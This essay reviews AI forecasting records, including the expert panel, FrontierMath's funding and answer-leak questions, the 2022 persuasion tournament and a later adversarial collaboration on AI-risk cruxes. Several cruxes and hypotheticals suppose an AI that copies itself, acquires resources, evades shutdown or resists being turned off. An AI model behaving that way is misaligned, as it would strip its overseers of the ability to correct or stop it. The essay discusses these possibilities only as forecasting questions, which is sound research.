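The 2026 survey closed on 25 January and covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. It resolves at the end of the year, but Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 give an early indication. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by December was 24 hours, which already seemed too low by early March. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed ten predictions about specific tasks and judged that AI was reaching them 30–50% faster than expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's forecast, but nothing suggested that an AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests.

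### The expert panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a broader membership than AI Digest's survey and has made larger errors on benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who joined the panel in August 2025, describes several of these errors in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% at the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

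In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this nearly matched the experts' forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

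The panel's numbers roughly match the old trend. If a horizon of 1.5 hours doubles every seven months, it reaches about 3.4 hours at the end of December. Todd's forecast of six hours, from the same starting point, requires the horizon to double about every four months. So a fairly small disagreement about the trend's speed could explain most of the gap between the two forecasts. METR's result makes a final figure as low as 3.4 hours unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the faster trend is right, because a single new model can put the record ahead of the trend for a while.

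### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Todd then compared groups of forecasters over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the results most, AI researchers underestimated them less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months. Of Todd's own formal forecasts, three were within the stated range and two were much too low.

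The most extreme case is mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd is probably right that most people underestimated progress on these questions. The ranking of groups is less certain, as are claims about AI forecasting in general.

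The choice of questions is part of the problem. Todd's comparison leans heavily on mathematics, coding and revenue, which have grown especially fast. Forecasters also overestimated some things. Steinhardt's entrants expected too much progress on adversarial images, and AI Digest's respondents expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too much public concern. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. The choice of questions is also biased more generally, because forecasting questions have to be about things that are easy to specify, and Cotra observes that such tasks are also easier for AI.

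The results are also correlated. The same few models set the records in mathematics, coding and time horizons, and their success brings in the revenue. If k results all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they give about as much information on a forecaster's average bias as this number of independent results:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five results with a pairwise correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.3 independent results. A forecaster who beat the panel on all five would have shown little more than that they correctly expected fast progress over those 18 months. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecaster would probably have come last on all five.

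Company leaders' good record depends on which predictions are compared. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Aidan McLau, of OpenAI, gave a 60% chance that one of the company's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. OpenAI's solution came about nine months after the deadline, so McLau's miss fits Todd's rule quite well. Musk's prediction fits the rule less easily. Company leaders also rarely give probabilities, so they can't be scored in the same way as superforecasters, and they have often seen results that others haven't. One entrant in Steinhardt's contest declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's score for months.

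The groups don't always fall in the same order either. Superforecasters were further off than experts in most of Todd's examples, but in the panel's spring survey their median time-horizon forecast was slightly higher than the experts'.

### Why a rise from 2% to 4% is large

Todd admits misreading low scores. On a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. It looks the same as a rise from 10% to 12% because both add two points.

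A score can't keep doubling once it passes 50%, so the odds of solving a problem, which are the share solved divided by the share not solved, are easier to follow. Suppose these odds double with each new generation of models. A benchmark that starts at 2% then goes to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who sees only the first step and adds two points per generation will expect 12% after five generations, when the score will be about 40%. They will be furthest off in the middle of the range, where each doubling adds the most points. Near the top, each doubling adds fewer points again, although a rise from 96% to 98% halves the number of failures.

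This explains some of the low forecasts, but not the first big miss. Steinhardt's entrants did expect MATH scores to nearly double in a year, from 6.9% to 12.7%, but the odds of a correct answer rose almost fourteenfold, which is nearly four doublings. Low scores are also uncertain. On a test of 290 problems, 2% is about six correct answers and 4% is about twelve, so a forecaster who treats every early doubling as a trend will sometimes be extrapolating from chance variation. Todd reports correcting the mistake by the end of 2025 and making more accurate forecasts since.

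### What a benchmark needs to settle a dispute

FrontierMath is used in most of these comparisons, and its history shows how hard it is to build a test that both sides of a dispute have reason to trust. Epoch AI commissioned hundreds of new problems from mathematicians, each with an answer that a computer can check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to research level, and Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a smaller set of harder problems.

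A forecast can be checked properly only if the test and its scoring stay the same until the result. After Steinhardt's 2023 round closed, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, compared with the official 69.6%. Some people said the higher score shouldn't count because the test assumed no calculators, since a program can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer. Others replied that the text of the Metaculus question didn't rule out running code. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that AI Digest's respondents were forecasting.

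When FrontierMath launched, about 7% of its problems were estimated to have errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports. A system gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so some of the rise in scores that year may have come from the corrections. But the corrections don't account for the panel's forecasting error, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 50% on the old version.

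AI developers should not have the answers to the benchmarks used to test their systems. In January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3's record score on FrontierMath, it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see them and their solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch AI was to hold out. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that raised the complaint, urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But he said Epoch AI "can't vouch for" the result until it had tested o3 on the held-out set, which was still in development,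 as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Later tests on held-out problems found no clear sign of cheating. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the ones it couldn't, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55%. On Tiers 1–3, the score was higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, at 52% compared with 42% on the rest. That difference could easily be chance, because a set of only 53 held-out solutions can reliably reveal only an advantage of about 15 points or more. The protection was also partial, since OpenAI had the text of all the Tier 1–3 problems and lacked only those 53 solutions.

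Someone other than the developer should run the test. OpenAI reported a higher score for o3 than Epoch AI did, though neither was necessarily dishonest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing time, and notes that OpenAI used a set of 180 problems where Epoch AI used 290. Any of these differences could change how a close forecasting question is settled, so the question should specify who will run the test and under what conditions. Outside testing may also be incomplete. AI Digest's RE-Bench question was about seven tasks, but the result that settled it covered only five, and nobody had tested some of the newest models.

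A benchmark used to test forecasts must also leave room for scores to rise. In January 2026 the record on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 31%. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on the corrected version of Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1–3, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. With FrontierMath saturated, people who disagreed about progress in 2027 could no longer use it to test their views.

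Its successor, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), avoids several of these problems. It uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, so there was no answer key to leak or to get wrong. Each model gets $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The best of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems (3%). That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it makes early results hard to interpret, since one more solution would raise the score by half. Nobody knows how many of the 68 any method can solve, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%. And once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it.

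Even a test without these faults would establish only the score, so it could not settle Lifland and Erdil's disagreement about what benchmark scores mean for AGI.

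## The 2022 tournament that paid forecasters to persuade each other

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid superforecasters and domain experts to try to settle their disagreements by arguing in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants mainly forecast threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but they also forecast AI benchmark scores and when advanced AI would arrive.

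A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback on accuracy takes too long to arrive and good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The new tournament therefore also paid people for giving persuasive reasons and for predicting what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that it was testing whether doing well at these two tasks is an early sign of a reliable long-run forecaster.

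### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, but the institute's own publications differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. A later post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which is probably right. About 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out, yet 78 answered a survey after the tournament, which would be a surprisingly high response from a group of only 80.

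The institute chose its experts from people who applied, so they weren't a representative sample of any field. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI.

Participants debated 59 questions. (The institute's count of 172 presumably treats each deadline as a separate question.) They worked in four stages:

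1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members made their final revisions.

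Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Together they wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on short-run questions. A bonus for a forecast about 2100 would motivate hardly anyone, so on long-run questions the institute also had participants predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded them for coming close.

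Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described some evidence for this method in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In an earlier experiment, 1,500 members of the public forecast questions that would soon resolve. A third had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for matching superforecasters' forecasts, which they couldn't see. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. But the method depends on the reference group having good judgment, and nobody knew which group had good judgment on AI. For its main long-run results, the institute used participants' own estimates, which earned them nothing.

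### What four months of argument changed

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The clearest before-and-after figures are for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts went from 6% in the first, private round to 3% by the end, and superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

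The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which moved them further from the experts. Karger puts little weight even on this much convergence. AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which may have reassured the experts, and about 51% of the experts dropped out. Karger thinks those who left wouldn't have changed their estimates much, but nobody can check that.

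The institute could not measure whether the groups converged on AI capabilities, because too few people forecast the shorter-run questions at both the start and the end. Karger considers this a flaw in the design. The groups' final forecasts on AI capabilities were closer together than those on extinction. Experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected this by 2050. The experts' median forecast for "advanced AI" was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and meet three other criteria.

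Hadshar also reports that the spread of predicted dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38% among superforecasters and widened by 35% among AI experts. The discussions may therefore have brought superforecasters closer to each other without bringing them closer to the experts. But only nine AI experts answered this question, so one or two people could account for the widening.

Vague definitions can explain only a little of the disagreement, since the organisers spent about six months writing precise ones. Even so, small changes in wording affected the answers. In the survey after the tournament, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance of arriving by 2070.

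### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing the evidence, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions where they would not be proved wrong. This explanation fits the finding that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

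Both findings could have other causes. The first could reflect a sincere disagreement about the long run, like the one between Lifland and Erdil. The second could arise if forecasters assume that others think as they do, because those with unusual views would then predict the group badly, whether or not their views are correct.

Participants' accounts suggest that many of them distrusted each other's evidence. Karger recalls experts basing a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters replying that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Such exchanges were repeated without resolving anything. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, met many others who saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes McCluskey's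 account, in which the main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and they began to think the problem might be solvable. This person probably had other, similar doubts that they never got round to mentioning.

McCluskey also noticed no one among the experts who knew much about machine learning, though each participant met only a small fraction of the others. If the experts McCluskey met were typical, superforecasters had some reason not to defer to the tournament's experts on AI.

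The format made persuasion harder. Participants exchanged written comments on a website, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted to set up calls. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Karger also concluded that there were too many questions and too little guidance for the debates, and the institute tried a more focused approach in a follow-up study.

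Better debates about capabilities would still have left much of the gap. When the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate for extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. New evidence also had little immediate effect. In May 2023, about two months after GPT-4's release, the institute asked a few participants again, and most kept their forecasts.

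### How the forecasts scored in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute compared both groups' probabilities with the outcomes of four AI questions. The last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
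| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

These ratios are likelihood ratios if each group's forecast is the probability of the result under its model of AI progress. The Olympiad result was 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7, times as likely under the experts' model. If one of the two models is right, someone who started with even odds between them should now be 79% confident in the experts' model. Someone who started 80% confident in the superforecasters' model should be down to about 52%.

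That is a large shift from one event, but the ratio only compares the two groups with each other. Both groups thought the result very unlikely. A forecaster who had given it a 30% chance would have beaten the experts by nearly the same ratio as the experts beat the superforecasters. Both forecasts had bad Brier scores, 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters.

If the four questions were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65, strong evidence for the experts. But rapid progress in language models affected all four. If each pair had a correlation of 0.7, the combined ratio would fall to roughly 4. The experts were also closer on the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024. Their median forecast was $65 million, the superforecasters' was $35 million, and a 2023 leak put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. But this result reflects the same rapid progress, as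 does much of the evidence behind Todd's ranking of forecasters.

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

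However, individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They may do worse on AI benchmarks, where scores can jump.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the accuracy gap between the groups, so combining forecasts helped far more than picking the more accurate group would have. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median can cancel out individual mistakes but not one that nearly everyone makes, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

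### Why the scores did not show whom to believe

Clancy's estimates of the returns to scientific research depended heavily on whether the calculation used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

The experts' better record on AI may reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in whatever technology they study, rather than better judgment. On climate technology both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Such a tendency would make AI experts look like good forecasters during an AI boom and climate experts look like bad ones when their technology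 stalled. Two climate questions and four closely related AI questions are too few to show whether this explanation is right.

The timing of the results also favours people who expected fast progress. Participants predicted a year for the Olympiad gold medal, and the question resolved by 2025 because AI reached that standard early. If AI had needed until 2035, the question would still be open. Early results on such questions therefore include only the milestones that arrived quickly. Questions with a fixed date, such as the one about hydrogen, don't have this problem.

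Short-run accuracy also didn't show whose long-run views to trust, since it had almost no correlation with estimates of risk by 2100. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he had expected an unclear result. The third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had given much the same short-run forecasts, so their scores were bound to be similar. Karger compares this to trying to tell the start of an exponential curve from a flat line.

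More questions resolve in 2030, but they may not settle the matter either. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so if he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he hasn't, it will be about 1.09 (99/91) in the superforecasters' favour, which is almost no evidence. The experts' 9% is also the median of only five people's forecasts.

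## Looking for the questions that would change minds

The 2022 tournament revealed a wide gap between experts and superforecasters, but its organisers had written the questions without knowing which answers would change anyone's mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find such questions themselves. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence should change their views.

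A crux is a question whose answer would change a disputant's view of the main dispute. Participants here disagreed about risk, not about when AI will reach any level of ability. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. But the method would work just as well for a dispute about dates, and several of the proposed cruxes were capability milestones.

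### How the collaboration worked

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Eleven participants were "sceptics" from the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The institute found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then through a wider search. Neither group was a representative sample.

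The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum, as in the tournament, but each also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes.

The search for cruxes had five steps:

1. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers chose 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes and developed four for forecasts of about an hour.
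2. Each participant gave the probability that the answer would be yes.
3. Each gave their forecast of catastrophe on the assumption that the answer was yes.
4. The organisers worked out what the forecast must be if the answer was no, since the two conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the participant's current forecast.
5. They calculated how much the participant should expect to learn from the answer.

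### What a question is worth

Suppose Alice gives a 20% chance to catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and says that her forecast would then rise to 28%. If x is her forecast should this not happen, then

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × x = 20%

so x is about 15.7%. Her forecast would rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3, and on average it would move 5.6 points in one direction or the other.

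Rosenberg and colleagues used the logarithmic score instead of this average because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%. When Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, her expected logarithmic score is 0.500, where lower is better. Knowing the answer to the crux would lower it to 0.490, and knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would lower it to zero. The crux therefore provides about 2% of the possible improvement, which is typical of the concerned group's better questions.

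When two people disagree about a forecast, the ideal crux is a question whose answer would lead them both to the same forecast. Suppose one person puts the catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, and both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree because one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. By 2030 nearly all of their disagreement would be gone. Nobody in the project found a crux like this.

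### The best cruxes and how much they would settle

The strongest crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Eleven people on each side made 121 opposing pairs, and for 49 of those pairs, answering this question would reduce their disagreement the most.

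The pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how the reduction comes about.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would drive them further apart, and a no would bring them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two probabilities of a yes into a single estimate of about 22%. With the outcomes weighted that way, the gap should shrink by about one percentage point, or 5% (5.35% on their logarithmic measure). It would shrink mainly because Yael would worry less if years passed without these abilities appearing.

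Even this small gain depends on whose probabilities one uses. A coherent forecaster can't expect a future answer to move their forecast in a particular direction, because if they did, they should move it now. Yael's own figures average to 22.9%, which is Yael's current forecast, so Yael should expect no narrowing. Blake, who thinks a yes is less likely, should expect Yael's forecast to drop to about 21% on average. The 5% is a compromise between these two expectations.

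Some pairs' disagreement would shrink more. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, and Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, would lose about 23% of their disagreement, largely because Riley put the chance of a yes at 55% and Flint put it at 1%. The next best convergent question for the median pair was whether the computing power needed for a top result on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month. Both sides regarded such a fall as a sign that AI had begun improving itself, but learning the answer would remove only about 1.4% of the median pair's disagreement.

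The answers to other questions would widen the disagreement. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI do what its developers intend) would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, wouldn't change hers either way. Since both thought a yes unlikely, they should expect to disagree about 10% more once they know the answer.

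### Capability milestones as cruxes

Most of the capability questions were weak. The table gives each group's median answers for six of them, all with deadlines around 2030. The medians in one row can come from different people, so they aren't exactly consistent with each other.

| Milestone | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned forecast of catastrophe, if yes / if no | Sceptics' forecast, if yes / if no |
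|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, get resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Computing needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.1% |
| AI forecasts better than the median of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
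| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium problem | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The sceptics expected slightly more of AI in coding and mathematics than the concerned group did. Someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe doesn't necessarily doubt its capabilities, which is one reason to be careful about inferring people's timelines from their risk forecasts.

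The mathematics question was resolved in September 2026, when OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem met the condition more than three years before the deadline. Both groups had thought this unlikely. The sceptics had given it twice the probability that the concerned group had, a likelihood ratio of 2 in the sceptics' favour, though both estimates came from about ten minutes' thought. Neither group had expected the result to change the dispute much. The median sceptic would move from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would end up slightly less worried than if AI had failed.

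Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and risk, and some pointed out that 4% growth had happened before without AI. Another was whether AI alone would write five review articles for respectable journals and five top-ten phone apps.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

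Over eight weeks, the median forecast of the chance of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out, which they could have learned without hearing the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the arguments had changed the forecasts so little.

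The first explanation was that the two sides had not engaged properly, as critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested. The hours of work count against this, and so does a survey at the end, in which each side listed the best arguments for both positions and the lists mostly matched. However, the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out that group's first argument, that human survival would require many things to go right. Three of the eleven concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against this explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, since people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

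On many questions, the groups also expected different outcomes by 2030, but no single answer would remove much of the disagreement. This was partly inevitable, because a sceptic's expected changes have to be small. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%. The organisers also asked about only one crux at a time. If AI evaded shutdown, rewrote its own software and swung an election, the sceptics might change their forecasts much more than their separate answers suggest.

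Differences over the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays in putting AI to use. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up further research, so that much more capable systems would soon follow.

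The two sides were much closer on a wider set of harms over a longer period. These harms included extinction, AI halving the human population, and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of them would happen within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the disagreement was about when AI would cause such harm, rather than whether it would. The concerned group put the chance at 35% before 2100 and 3% in the century after that, while the sceptics put it at 7.6% and 12%.

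The last explanation was a difference in worldview that went beyond AI. Sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that forecasts built on long chains of reasoning usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Each side also trusted its own people. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the alignment researchers changing their minds.

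This explanation fits the evidence, but the project couldn't test it because the researchers didn't ask the same people about other subjects. A reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested a simpler cause, that anyone predicting a break with history has to supply a theory, while anyone predicting continuity can point to the record. On that view, the concerned group relied on theory because of the position they were defending, not because they generally prefer theory. Another reader thought that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. But those records are for short-run questions, so they show less about who can judge an argument about 2100.

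The same lack of movement occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a shift in someone's beliefs, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Whether people know what would change their minds

The method relies on people predicting their own reactions, and there is little evidence that they can. One question was about two AI-caused disasters within three years of each other, the second much larger than the first. Concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. With more time, the disasters went from a reason for alarm to almost reassuring. Individual answers to the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%.

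Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but three of them later lowered their forecasts because of policy news.

Two people may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If the question supposes that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried participant may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture an incident that only technically meets the resolution criteria. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would react the same way to any actual event. More precise wording helps, but it can't cover every way a question might resolve.

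### METR's pilot on faster AI progress

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that applied conditional forecasts to AI progress. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

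The measure was effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, its effective compute is four times as high. No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so the question used a hypothetical panel of experts to judge their relative economic value.

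The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various milestones by 2027. When the milestone was AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' only to 20.5%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5.

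METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. That holds only if AI succeeds. Suppose a superforecaster at 8% thinks AI has a 25% chance of succeeding and would move to 18% if it did. If AI failed, they would have to drop to about 4.7%, while an expert who barely reacts would stay near 20%, so the gap would grow to about 15 points. As with Blake and Yael, the answer can move the two sides' forecasts closer together or further apart, and they disagree about which is more likely.

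High scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks that take people about a day, would persuade hardly anyone. Many participants already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027, so seeing it happen wouldn't change their views much. Some also doubted that the tasks captured the novelty and open-ended planning that research requires. The groups disagreed more about a third milestone, in which a panel of experts agrees that AI could replace human researchers. If that happened, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

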